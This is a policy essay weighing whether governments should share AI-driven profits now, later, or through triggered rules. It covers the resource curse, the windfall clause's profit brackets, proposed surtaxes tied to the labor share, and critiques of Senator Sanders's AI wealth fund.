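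The land reforms in South Korea and Taiwan that Acemoglu and Robinson describe are a stronger precedent than the GI Bill. In 1949, with communists winning the civil war in China, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland. Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its farmland between 1949 and 1953. Both countries stayed relatively equal for decades, although neither became a democracy until much later. In the model, a single large transfer can have lasting effects if it leaves poor people with enough to start investing, because they no longer depend on next year's payment.

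Company shares may be less secure than farmland. A family that farms its own land can live on what it grows, whereas a shareholder depends on managers to declare dividends and on courts to enforce the claim. If those who control AI could ignore a tax law, they could probably ignore small shareholders too. Shares do have one advantage, because large investors rely on the same property rights and would have to weaken them only for small shareholders.

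Drago and Laine put less faith in laws. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that institutional solutions alone won't be stable, because the incentive to stop caring about people would remain. Drago and Laine would rather develop technology that makes workers more useful and spreads control of AI widely, so that the powerful keep needing people for as long as possible. They do want some laws now, to forbid AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, reform campaign finance and anti-corruption law, and speed up courts and legislatures. They also want governments to prepare a public wealth fund, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, in case most people stop being economically useful.

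Under Carvalho's program, competition authorities would consider how much of the economy one person or company controls, as well as consumer prices. Some legislators would be citizens chosen by lot, as council members were in ancient Athens, because they would be less likely to belong to an elite. Democracies outside the United States would develop their own AI, partly to have AI companies at home to tax. The program includes no new tax or public stake. Carvalho expects AI companies to fight the competition rules with lobbyists and lawyers, and thinks the public may need allies among rival factions of the elite.

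Of these writers, only Huang and Manning recommend immediately adopting what amounts to a sharing law. Fear of losing bargaining power is a reason to acquire assets early and to protect elections, but it is much less useful for deciding what the tax rate on AI profits should be in 2027.

### Do votes, courts and armies depend on work?

The argument fails if people keep their political power after they lose their economic value. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and governments already pay large sums to people who don't work, such as pensioners. Politicians need these people's support to win elections, even if they pay little tax. Women's suffrage also suggests that people can gain rights without threatening a revolution, since Acemoglu and Robinson give more weight to other explanations for it.

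But the right to vote doesn't always give people much power. In the German Empire after 1870, every man over 25 could vote for the parliament, but the parliament couldn't appoint ministers. Landlords in the countryside were also able to control how people voted, because people voted aloud. An AI elite wouldn't need to abolish elections if it could control the candidates, the news or the officials who carry out the law.

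Courts can still act against very rich companies as long as the state is stronger than they are. *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an earlier Collective Intelligence Project essay by Huang and Manning, concedes that governments have done this before. The United States broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at just under 2% of American output in the 1970s. The British Crown took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. The essay even considers it likely that governments would split up, regulate or nationalize an AI company before its profits reached 1% of world output. This seriously weakens the claim that later action will be impossible. However, a government that seizes a company need not share the profits with the public.

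The link between work and power looks strongest in the armed forces. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small class of chariot warriors could have the best arms, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large armies of foot soldiers, so power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. Autonomous drones could reverse this if a few people controlled them. A president who wants to ignore an election result today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse.

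This is a good reason to worry about who commands military AI, but a weaker reason to pass a tax quickly. A tax passed in 2027 wouldn't stop someone with an army of drones from canceling it in 2035, but rules requiring several independent people to approve the use of such weapons might. In a country where the elected government keeps control of its armed forces, the public's position in 2035 depends much more on elections than on strikes.

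It is also unclear whether the public's bargaining power is greatest now. Dorrell quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects "a massive fight" once AI visibly changes people's lives. A sharing law might be easier to win when 15% of workers have lost their jobs, but companies still depend on most of the rest, than when most voters have noticed little change. But that period could be short. Drago and Laine fear that a society might realize full automation is coming and then go through it within a single election cycle, which would leave legislators little time to write a tax law and set up a way to collect the tax.

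### Does resource wealth weaken democracy?

Oil states are the closest existing test of what happens when a government's income stops depending on its people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for differences in income.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They pointed out that oil states differ from other countries in many ways that have nothing to do with oil, so comparing countries can mislead. When they followed individual countries over long periods, they found that growing reliance on resources did not make governments more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appears only from the late 1970s, after governments had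 taken control of oil income that foreign companies used to keep. The disagreement is partly about which years to count, and it leaves the general claim less well supported than the phrase "resource curse" suggests.

The effect of a windfall on a country seems to depend heavily on the institutions it already has. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil, is the usual example. This is encouraging for today's established democracies, and it supports Drago and Laine's view that reforms to courts, campaign finance and the civil service should come before the wealth from AI arrives.

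Autocracies with similar resources can also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, according to research by Eibl and Hertog that Drago and Laine quote. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in states such as Oman to rulers' fear of revolt.

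That explanation fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and it is why Drago and Laine find Oman's success less reassuring than it looks. A ruler who pays out of fear can stop once he is no longer afraid, and AI surveillance could remove that fear.

The reply by Andersen and Ross raises a problem for sharing laws. If oil harms democracy mainly when governments collect the income, a successful tax on AI profits could do similar harm, because it would let a government finance itself without relying on its citizens. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine would take a rise toward about 75%, the share Saudi Arabia gets from oil, as evidence that the curse had begun. Dorrell warns that a government living on payments from a few technology companies might start to listen mainly to those companies. Giving citizens their own shares would leave less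 of the money in the government's hands, as long as it couldn't easily take the shares back.

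## The case for waiting until the gains appear

The argument for acting early fails if a later legislature would be able and willing to tax AI. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog essay from around the end of 2024, argues that this is fairly likely as long as governments stay democratic. Voters may oppose wealth taxes while the economy still needs capitalism to grow, but they may be less generous toward "immortal unemployed plutocrats" once it doesn't. The essay also argues that an early campaign would probably achieve little. Elizabeth Warren and Thomas Piketty already push for a wealth tax and keep losing, and their chances would improve by less than a percentage point even if everyone who expects superhuman AI joined them.

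On this view, the urgent task is to keep the government democratic, and the tax can come later. The essay suggests that the White House ask AI companies to make their systems obey the US government rather than the company when the two conflict. That might stop a company from overpowering the state, but it would also help a president who wanted to ignore an election.

Not everyone who opposed the American bills of 2026 wants to wait. The libertarian Reason Foundation comes close to that position. Its *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* accepts that AI may justify changes to the tax system "down the road", but calls today's predictions overconfident. In *Will the AI Apocalypse Come for the Tax Code?*, Bunn and Muresianu of the Tax Foundation see no need for special rules at all. Fortune ran their essay under a headline saying that the tax code "doesn't need an apocalypse clause". Some critics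 on the left share Senator Sanders's aims and object only to the government owning shares. Losing the chance to legislate later would defeat the purpose of waiting, but it wouldn't matter to people who want no special law.

### What it would cost to support everyone

American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to an article by Ethan Zuckerman in Prospect. Replacing all of that income would take about 40% of current American output of roughly $30 trillion a year. If the economy grew tenfold, the same $12 trillion would be 4% of output, and if it grew a hundredfold, 0.4%. Someone who expects growth on that scale can reasonably ask why a country should fight over taxes now when a much lower rate will be enough later.

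Trammell and Patel add two reasons why sharing should get easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn because high taxes discourage work and entrepreneurship, but that discouragement would no longer matter if machines did the work. People also tend to find unequal incomes from capital less fair than unequal wages, especially when the capital is inherited. A government might therefore equalize capital income without weakening respect for other personal rights.

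The bill would be much harder to pay in the middle of the transition. Suppose AI has eliminated a quarter of all wages while output has grown by only 10%. Wages have fallen by $3 trillion and output has risen by $3 trillion, so all other incomes combined have risen by $6 trillion. The state would have to take half of that gain to replace the lost wages, so a very small tax would not be enough at this stage. Zuckerman even expects the cost of replacing wages to outpace the wealth that AI generates. That seems too pessimistic, because an employer who stops paying a wage either keeps the money or passes it on through lower prices.

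A low cost also doesn't mean that anyone will pay it. Rich countries give well under 1% of their income in foreign aid. They could afford far more, but the people who need the aid can't vote for it. Zvi, who makes the affordability argument, expects a democracy that kept real control over capital to redistribute on a massive scale. If ordinary people lost that control, Zvi writes, whatever they received would be charity.

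### People who already live on transfers

Rich countries support many people whose work earns little or nothing, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) see no law of nature that would prevent such payments from continuing indefinitely. They argue that taxpayers enforce payment on each other. If one rich person cheats, the others in effect organize against the cheat by funding the legal system, and they keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. This arrangement can work even if the recipients have nothing to offer in return.

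People who think that political power depends on work consider this arrangement too fragile. Trammell and Ho suspect this worry is too fatalistic but understand why people want a firmer guarantee. By the same logic, a country might not need any policy, because robot owners could refuse to cooperate with any owner who didn't make a yearly gift to the rest of the population. But a shock or a new deal among the owners could end the gifts, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such gifts.

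Pensioners also have political support beyond their own votes. Many have working children who would otherwise have to support them, and most workers expect to draw a pension one day. People who receive disability or poverty benefits are a better test of how a democracy would treat people who had lost their economic value. Their benefits tend to be smaller than pensions and to come with more conditions, which suggests that a democracy would keep paying such people, but perhaps not very much.

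After full automation, most voters would be recipients, so they could outvote the payers more easily than pensioners can today. But the payers would be few and extremely rich, whereas today's welfare states draw on millions of taxpayers, hardly any of whom could threaten the government alone.

The most extreme option that Trammell and Ho discuss would give each citizen some valuable equipment and a switch to turn it off. People could then withhold machines as strikers now withhold their work. Owners would have good reason to resist this, so a public that wanted such switches would probably have to demand them while it still had some bargaining power.

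### Nobody knows where the profits will land

Legislators who act early have to guess who will profit from AI. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profits from a new technology have usually gone to people who own something the technology makes more useful. Railroads, for example, did more for the people who traded goods than for the railroads' owners. Astral Codex Ten notes that the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo. Even Nvidia's position may not last, because designing chips is intellectual work that a sufficiently advanced AI could do.

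The leading AI companies' prospects are uncertain too. American Action Forum's *AI*, a conservative critique of government stakes, points out that these companies keep overtaking each other. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026) cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI's operating losses were 237% in 2024 and 160% in 2025, apparently as a share of revenue. R Street, a free-market institute, adds that a price war and cheap Chinese models make profits harder to reach. Anthropic did report a profitable second quarter in 2026, though Zuckerman notes that many observers suspect careful accounting ahead of its share sale. Zuckerman also describes how Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Deals like this make it hard to tell how much of the boom comes from outside customers.

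Economists call the benefit of postponing a choice until more is known "option value." Suppose the profits will go either to the companies that build AI models or to the companies that own data centers, with equal probability, and that a tax on the right group would raise 20 units of revenue a year. A legislature that picks one group now would raise 10 on average. A legislature that waits would raise 20 if it can still pass the tax, so waiting is better if the chance of passing it later is above 50%. If the legislature could instead raise 16 now with a clumsier tax on both groups, waiting would be better only if that chance were above 80%.

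The value of waiting depends on whether the legislature will still be able to pass the tax later, and it may be least able to do so when the tax would raise the most. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out modest, so that the tax would raise 10 a year, or transformative, so that it would raise 1,000. If the legislature could still act in every modest case but in only 40% of the transformative ones, it would keep its power 70% of the time, but its expected revenue would be only about 41% of what it would be if it never lost that power. Trammell and Ho think that technology will keep adding new ways to distribute control over machines, but they warn that the number of politically feasible options may at some point start to shrink.

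Uncertainty about who will profit from AI is a better argument against narrow laws than against early ones. A tax on tokens or on a list of named companies may miss the eventual winners, while a tax on all large profits doesn't require lawmakers to predict them. Korinek and Lockwood treat uncertainty as a reason for the government to hold shares early. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but the government can still tax workers. If AI replaces those workers, the shares should pay more just as revenue from wages declines. A broad portfolio would provide better insurance than shares in a few AI companies, because it would also include the companies that profit from using AI.

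The left-leaning economist Dean Baker worries that the fund would depend on a wildly overvalued asset, Common Dreams reports. The risk depends on how the government gets the shares. If it borrows money to buy them, it will still owe the debt after a crash. If companies hand them over as a tax, a crash would leave the fund smaller than expected, which is a serious problem mainly if the government has already promised the money to people. Sanders's annual payment looks risky for this reason. Cameron (2026) calculates in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the promised 5% dividend is about ten times what technology shares usually pay in cash. To keep up, the fund would have to sell shares or force the companies to pay out money they would otherwise invest.

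### Leaving the stock to grow

Taxing AI too heavily at the start could leave less to tax later. Korinek and Lockwood study this problem in an extreme future in which AI systems own all the capital and people live entirely on what the state collects from those systems. They compare the tax to harvesting a growing stock. Taking too much makes later harvests smaller, while taking too little means people go without now for the sake of future people who will be much richer.

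In the model, the AI uses its capital to produce more, spends part of the result on its own goals and keeps the rest. The state takes a fixed share of what the AI has kept, and the remainder is the AI's capital for the next year. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year, regardless of how productive the AI is or what its goals are. More patient societies should therefore tax less and let the AI's capital grow.

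Suppose a stock of 100 grows to 120 in a year, after the AI's own spending. A 4% tax takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2, while a 10% tax takes 12 and leaves 108. If the stock keeps growing 20% a year before tax, the 10% tax raises more each year for the first 15 years, and the 4% tax raises more every year after that.

This argument for starting low is weaker than it looks, because the tax falls on the whole stock. In the example, a 4% tax takes 4.8 of the year's growth of 20, or 24%. The best rate in the model is also the same every year, including the first. The model therefore doesn't support collecting nothing until the gains are large, though people in it have no wages to live on while they wait.

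Fast growth can also favor a higher rate. The 4% result assumes that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are. Korinek and Lockwood think it is more realistic to assume that each further 1% matters less as people get richer. On that assumption, it makes sense to tax more now, since people in a fast-growing economy will soon be rich anyway. With growth of 20% a year before tax, as in the example, the best rate rises to about 11%, taking almost two thirds of the year's growth.

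The model assumes that the state can always collect the tax. If the state had a 5% chance each year of permanently losing this power, and its earlier actions didn't affect how people lived afterward, the best rate in the simplest version would rise from 4% to about 9%. People who fear that AI owners will escape taxation should therefore want the state to collect more sooner. The argument for restraint also doesn't cover rents, since Korinek and Lockwood would set a tax of close to 100% on any rents the state could identify.

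The R Street Institute makes a more immediate argument about growth, warning that Sanders's bill would take money that AI companies need for research and let China take the lead. This argument rests partly on describing the bill as a tax on gross receipts. According to the Cato Institute (2026), which also opposes the bill, companies would pay in stock instead of cash, so the tax itself would not drain their research budgets. But if the government had just taken half of a company, investors might demand much better terms before putting more money into it.

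### Could ordinary taxes do the job?

A clear advantage of Bunn and Muresianu's position is that an ordinary profits tax doesn't require lawmakers to define an AI company or predict which companies will profit from AI. If AI raises profits at a trucking company or a drugmaker, the tax office collects more without a new law, as South Korea's did from its chipmakers. Shareholders who sell at a profit also pay capital gains tax.

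How well this would work depends on how heavily governments actually tax capital. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxes labor at about 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. In the invented economy from earlier, workers first get 60 out of 100 and later get 100 out of 1,000. If labor there were taxed at 25% and all capital income at 5%, revenue would rise from 17 to 70 but fall from 17% of output to 7%. To keep it at 17%, the government would have to pass a law raising the rate on capital to about 16%, but it would not need a new kind of tax.

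Michel disputes the estimate in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, pointing out that companies can deduct wages in full in the year they pay them. If a company had to spread the deduction for a robot over several years, the robot would get worse tax treatment than a worker. If Michel is right and the two rates are closer together, existing taxes would keep up with automation better than the example suggests.

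Korinek and Lockwood describe another weakness of corporate tax. It lets companies deduct depreciation and interest, which together roughly exempt the ordinary return on an investment. When companies can write off machines faster than they wear out, the tax can even subsidize debt-financed investment. The existing system should therefore capture a reasonable share of AI profits if they come mostly from monopoly power, but it could collect very little if competition drives them down to the ordinary return, however much of the economy runs on AI. Korinek and Lockwood think corporate tax could still be a starting point for the harvesting tax, since tax offices already know how to tax legal entities that aren't people.

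People can prefer ordinary taxes without wanting to keep today's rates. In August 2026, after Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on data centers and limits on their tax benefits, Gordon and Elena Patel (not the Patel who wrote with Trammell) complained in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers were choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes were for. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, they want lawmakers to look at how the country taxes capital income in general instead of singling out AI. Their options include higher rates on corporate profits and capital gains, a wealth tax and a broad consumption tax. Congress could pass any of these now, so people who reject special AI taxes may still want to act early.

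### When the regulator owns the company

Critics from across the political spectrum object that a government with shares in AI companies would have to regulate its own investment. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, a conservative op-ed, warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure these companies never fail. The American Action Forum expects the companies to use their connections to win rules that keep out competitors, and their customers to wonder whether choosing another supplier would offend the White House. It adds that American law forbids one person to serve on the boards of two competing companies, because the companies might coordinate. Sanders's plan would put different people on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they would all represent the federal government.

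On the left, the main worry is who runs that government. Baker, in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes himself as a big fan of Sanders but argues that President Trump already uses federal power over businesses to enrich himself and his family. Sanders would have an independent commission manage the shares. In a later article for CEPR, Baker replies that the Supreme Court has let the president choose who runs every agency except the Federal Reserve, so the commission might not stay independent. Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, is as worried about AI as Sanders but also rejects the fund. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, are milder. They don't completely oppose taking shares, but think there are better ways to reach the senator's goals. (The first author is Nathan Sanders, not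 the senator.)

The fund also has defenders. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) finds none of the objections compelling. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership stakes.

Some critics fear that the government would protect AI companies, while others, including the R Street Institute, fear that it would hold them back. Sanders openly wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Cameron thinks this conflicts with Sanders's promise to share the profits, since slower companies would be worth less and the fund would lose a vote with every share it sold to raise cash. If the purpose is to regulate AI, Cameron sees no reason to do it through share ownership.

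Zuckerman suspects that AI companies see an opportunity in the conflict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed giving 5% of the company to a national fund and suggested that competitors do the same. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the idea. Zuckerman thinks 5% might be a bargain if it made the government reluctant to regulate. The article's example is Norway, which put its oil revenue into a fund now worth well over $2 trillion and still issues licenses to drill in the Arctic.

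But Norway's fund holds shares in thousands of companies around the world. The country depends on oil because of the revenue the industry brings in, and a government that depended on taxing AI profits could become just as reluctant to restrict AI. Owning shares in AI companies would add to the conflict by giving the government board seats and an investment that loses value on the day a regulator announces a strict new rule. Governments could reduce this conflict by holding shares without votes or by spreading the fund across the whole economy. Waiting would not reduce it, because a state that acquired its shares after AI dominated the economy would have even more money at stake.

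## The case for agreeing now on payments due only if profits are huge

A legislature that acts early has to guess who will profit from AI, but if it waits, the winners may be too powerful to tax. The third position is to set the rule now and base the payments on profits. Companies would then owe little if AI turns out to be an ordinary industry, but one that earned more than any company in history would already be legally bound to give the public a share.

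Carvalho's argument about fair rules applies here too, since companies that don't know whether they will win have less reason to object. A rule about distant profits also takes almost nothing from anyone this year, so it should be easier to pass than a tax that starts immediately.

### The windfall clause

The best-known version is a contract, so it needs no legislature. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. It didn't put a number on such profits, but O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) did in the full report that followed, also titled *The Windfall Clause*. The group worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and received some of its funding from OpenAI.

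A company's payment depends on its yearly profit before tax relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. The illustrative rates work like income tax brackets.

| Part of the year's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
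| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company earns a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the last $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

The 1% bracket is meant to let everyone test the arrangement with small payments before trillions of dollars are at stake. Large American companies already give away about that share of their profits. A company that had been paying for years would also struggle to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached this bracket. World output is now around $120 trillion, which puts the first threshold near $120 billion, and several technology companies earn more than that before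 tax. A company with a profit of $160 billion would owe $400 million, which is 1% of the $40 billion above the threshold.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the profits in their example by 2060. If it succeeds, it owes $488.12 billion every year from then on. Investors value distant money less than money today, so the calculation multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. All the future payments together are then worth about $65 billion in 2019, and a 1% chance of owing them costs about $650 million. (The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, puts that cost at about $1.1 billion.) For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $446.7 million that year, or about $414 million in the 2010 dollars that the calculation uses.

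The company would get something in return before it had to pay. It might recruit researchers more easily, since many prefer to work for a company they consider responsible. One study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Governments might be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that had already agreed to share. Without a clause, the company might not keep the whole windfall, because a furious public could demand a larger part of it.

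The low expected cost is also the basis of the legal argument. Shareholders can sue directors who give away too much of the company's money. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts usually defer to directors but expect gifts to be reasonable. Those courts use the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. The one Delaware case on this point concerned gifts to a museum. One side valued the gifts at 7% of the company's income and the other at 15% to 17%, and the courts let the gifts stand without deciding which side was right.

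O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a judge should look at what the clause was likely to cost on the day the directors signed it. They compare the clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million, and those options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Granting them may have been a sensible decision in 2005, even though the pay looks absurdly generous in hindsight.

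The argument was easier to make in 2019 than it is now. For a company that sees a 10% chance of a windfall in 2036, the first method gives an expected cost of about $170 billion. The clause takes roughly a tenth of the expected windfall in both cases, and it looked cheap in 2019 only because the windfall was so remote. Investors who buy AI companies at today's prices are partly paying for the chance of a windfall, so they have good reason to object to the clause.

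O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive. They also point out that directors must protect their shareholders, so a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect enormous profits soon. The companies most willing to sign may therefore be the least likely to pay.

### Ways out of the promise

The obvious way to avoid paying is to book the profits in a subsidiary that never signed the agreement. A carefully written contract can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of everything it owns, anywhere in the world. Because the parent is bound, moving its headquarters abroad would not end the obligation. The people owed the money would still need a court that could reach the company's assets, so O'Keefe and colleagues recommend choosing a legal system with broad jurisdiction.

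Selling the AI to a company not bound by the clause doesn't help the shareholders much either. If the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two thirds, they keep $1 trillion. If they sell it for $2 trillion instead, the price counts as profit, so the clause takes two thirds of that and leaves them about $670 billion. They gain only if the buyer pays more than $3 trillion, and then the public gains too. But the clause can't stop researchers from quitting and building a rival system at a new company that hasn't signed it.

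A company can also avoid showing a profit. If it spends everything it earns on training larger models, it can dominate an industry and owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues consider tying the payments to the company's market value, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss. OpenAI used a different version of the idea, capping its investors' returns, but later abandoned the cap.

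The brackets leave a larger gap. One company with profits of 9% of world output would owe 1.6% of world output. If ten companies earned 0.9% each, they would owe 0.08% between them, a twentieth as much, although workers would have lost just as much income to capital. The clause would therefore raise a lot if one company captured the gains, but little if they spread across chipmakers, data centers and thousands of businesses that use AI.

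Investors might also prefer a rival that hasn't signed. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company pay the public in shares and sell new investors shares with a prior claim on the windfall. That would help the company raise money, but the more of these priority shares it sells, the less is left for the public.

The contract might also be impossible to enforce. A company that owed these sums would be, in the report's words, "one of the most powerful agents in the world". It could outspend its opponents in court or bribe the judge. The proposed defenses include making the company pay the other side's lawyers and giving them access to any AI that would help the company win. These defenses depend on the company obeying court orders, and the report concedes that a contract can't do much if it doesn't.

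Huang and Manning object that power will already be concentrated by the time the clause pays out. Their Collective Intelligence Project essay imagines a company that earns 10% of world output, where perhaps tens of thousands of employees decide how to divide a small donation among billions of people. They mistakenly put the donation at less than 2% of profits. Under the clause's brackets, it would be 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of the company's profits.

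Under the corrected clause the company would pay more, but the objection still applies because the company would keep the other 82% and the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues want safeguards on the spending, such as electing some of the people who distribute the money and giving ordinary people the right to challenge them in court. But they would also consider giving companies some influence over how the money is spent, to persuade them to sign. They leave open who should control advanced AI.

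### A tax that waits for a measured event

A law could work the same way without needing volunteers. American cities have done something similar on a small scale. When they help pay for a sports arena, the contract sometimes entitles the public to a share if the owner later sells the team at a huge profit. A state could attach the same kind of condition to AI subsidies or data center permits, or apply the rule to everyone through the tax code.

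For example, a legislature could pass a surtax on capital income today with a rate of zero while the labor share is at least 55%, rising by half a percentage point for each point the share falls below that. In the invented economy from earlier, where workers first receive 60 out of 100, the surtax initially raises nothing. If output grows to 1,000 and the labor share falls to 10%, the rate reaches 22.5% and the surtax raises about 203, or a fifth of output. The amount raised doesn't depend on how many companies earn the profits.

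The gradual rate matters because if a 20% tax started as soon as the labor share fell below 50%, a tiny difference in a government statistic would determine whether an enormous sum was due. Companies would have a strong incentive to dispute the statistic, and investors would rush to sell their shares just before the tax began. The windfall clause avoids a similar jump by applying each rate only to the profits within its bracket.

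The event that triggers payments determines which futures the law covers. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines scenarios with different combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, lost jobs and a larger capital share. A tax triggered by unemployment would never start if people kept their jobs while most new income went to owners. It could also start by mistake in an ordinary recession, when higher taxes would do the most damage.

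The labor share is closer to what a sharing law is meant to address, and it tends to rise in recessions because profits usually fall faster than wages. But statisticians must decide how much of a self-employed person's income counts as wages, and they later revise their estimates. If the law waits for two years of reliable data, the tax could take effect after much of the transition is over.

A trigger based on company profits is quicker to check than one based on the national labor share, because auditors already examine company accounts. But it is easier to manipulate, because each company controls its own spending and can do little to change the labor share.

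A government could bias the national figures, though. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job numbers. If a statistic could trigger a large tax, both the White House and the industry would care a great deal about who compiled it. Representative Casar's token tax would also require somebody to decide whether AI had caused the unemployment. A formula that used several published statistics would leave less room for that kind of argument, but would be harder for voters to follow.

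### What the AI companies propose

Both leading American AI companies have tied policy proposals to measured events, though mostly proposals for spending. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". One is a package of temporary help for workers, such as cash assistance and wage insurance, that would expand when measures of disruption passed a preset threshold and shrink as conditions improved.

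An automatic rule can reduce such help as well as increase it. The libertarian analyst Crews (2026), in *Welcome to the Machine*, doubts that the help would ever shrink, because government programs rarely end. That is a fair worry about programs in general, but the United States already has a program that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rises far enough and stops the extension when unemployment falls.

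The same OpenAI paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, the paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out who would pay for the fund. The paper also suggests shifting taxes from wages toward corporate profits and capital gains.

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* called OpenAI's paper more visionary than anything policymakers had produced. A former Senate staffer quoted by Fortune (2026) credited OpenAI with writing the ideas down but said people had made most of the same points at Senate forums years earlier.

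Anthropic's first list of ideas, from 2025, was tentative. According to its own summary, the list included taxes on AI consumption as one possible way to pay for worker training. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, goes further and sorts its measures by how badly AI disrupts the labor market. With unemployment around 5%, much like today, it would expand investment accounts that give people a stake in company shares. The highest tier is for a break in the link between work and income. Anthropic treats rising unemployment during fast economic growth as the clearest warning, but would also have governments watch wages and labor's share of income.

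In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported "mechanisms such as universal basic income" if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei would pay for this with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

With a triggered tax, the legislature decides in advance, whereas Anthropic's tiers guide later decisions. The framework describes how to judge whether the next tier is needed, but somebody still has to make that judgment and a legislature has to act on it. By then the owners of AI may have much more money to resist with.

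The tiers also depend on economic statistics that governments don't yet collect well. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* notes that the tiers assume better measurement and a dedicated government unit to analyze the data. AI companies now hold much of the detailed information about which tasks their customers give to AI. If the government had to rely on the companies for that information, they would be helping to decide when their own taxes went up.

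They are also paying for some of the research. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in computing credits, for 14 independent projects. One, led by the American Enterprise Institute, will connect signs of disruption to response plans. Another will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes, so workers don't have to prove that AI took a particular job. The Tax Foundation, whose analysts saw no need for special AI rules, will study how AI could change the sources of public revenue. OpenAI says it wants these groups to challenge its assumptions. The results are due in 2027 and will deserve the same scrutiny as any research funded by an interested company.

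### The 5% offer

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of its shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and reports that the company had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year. Taxpayers would not have to pay for donated shares. Canada is paying for its stake in the AI company Cohere, and agreed in October to invest up to $1.6 billion (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*).

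Shares worth $42.6 billion, divided among about 340 million Americans, come to $125 each. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, the rate in the Sanders bill, each person would receive about $6 a year. If it paid out the 0.5% or so that technology shares usually pay in cash, each person would receive 63 cents a year.

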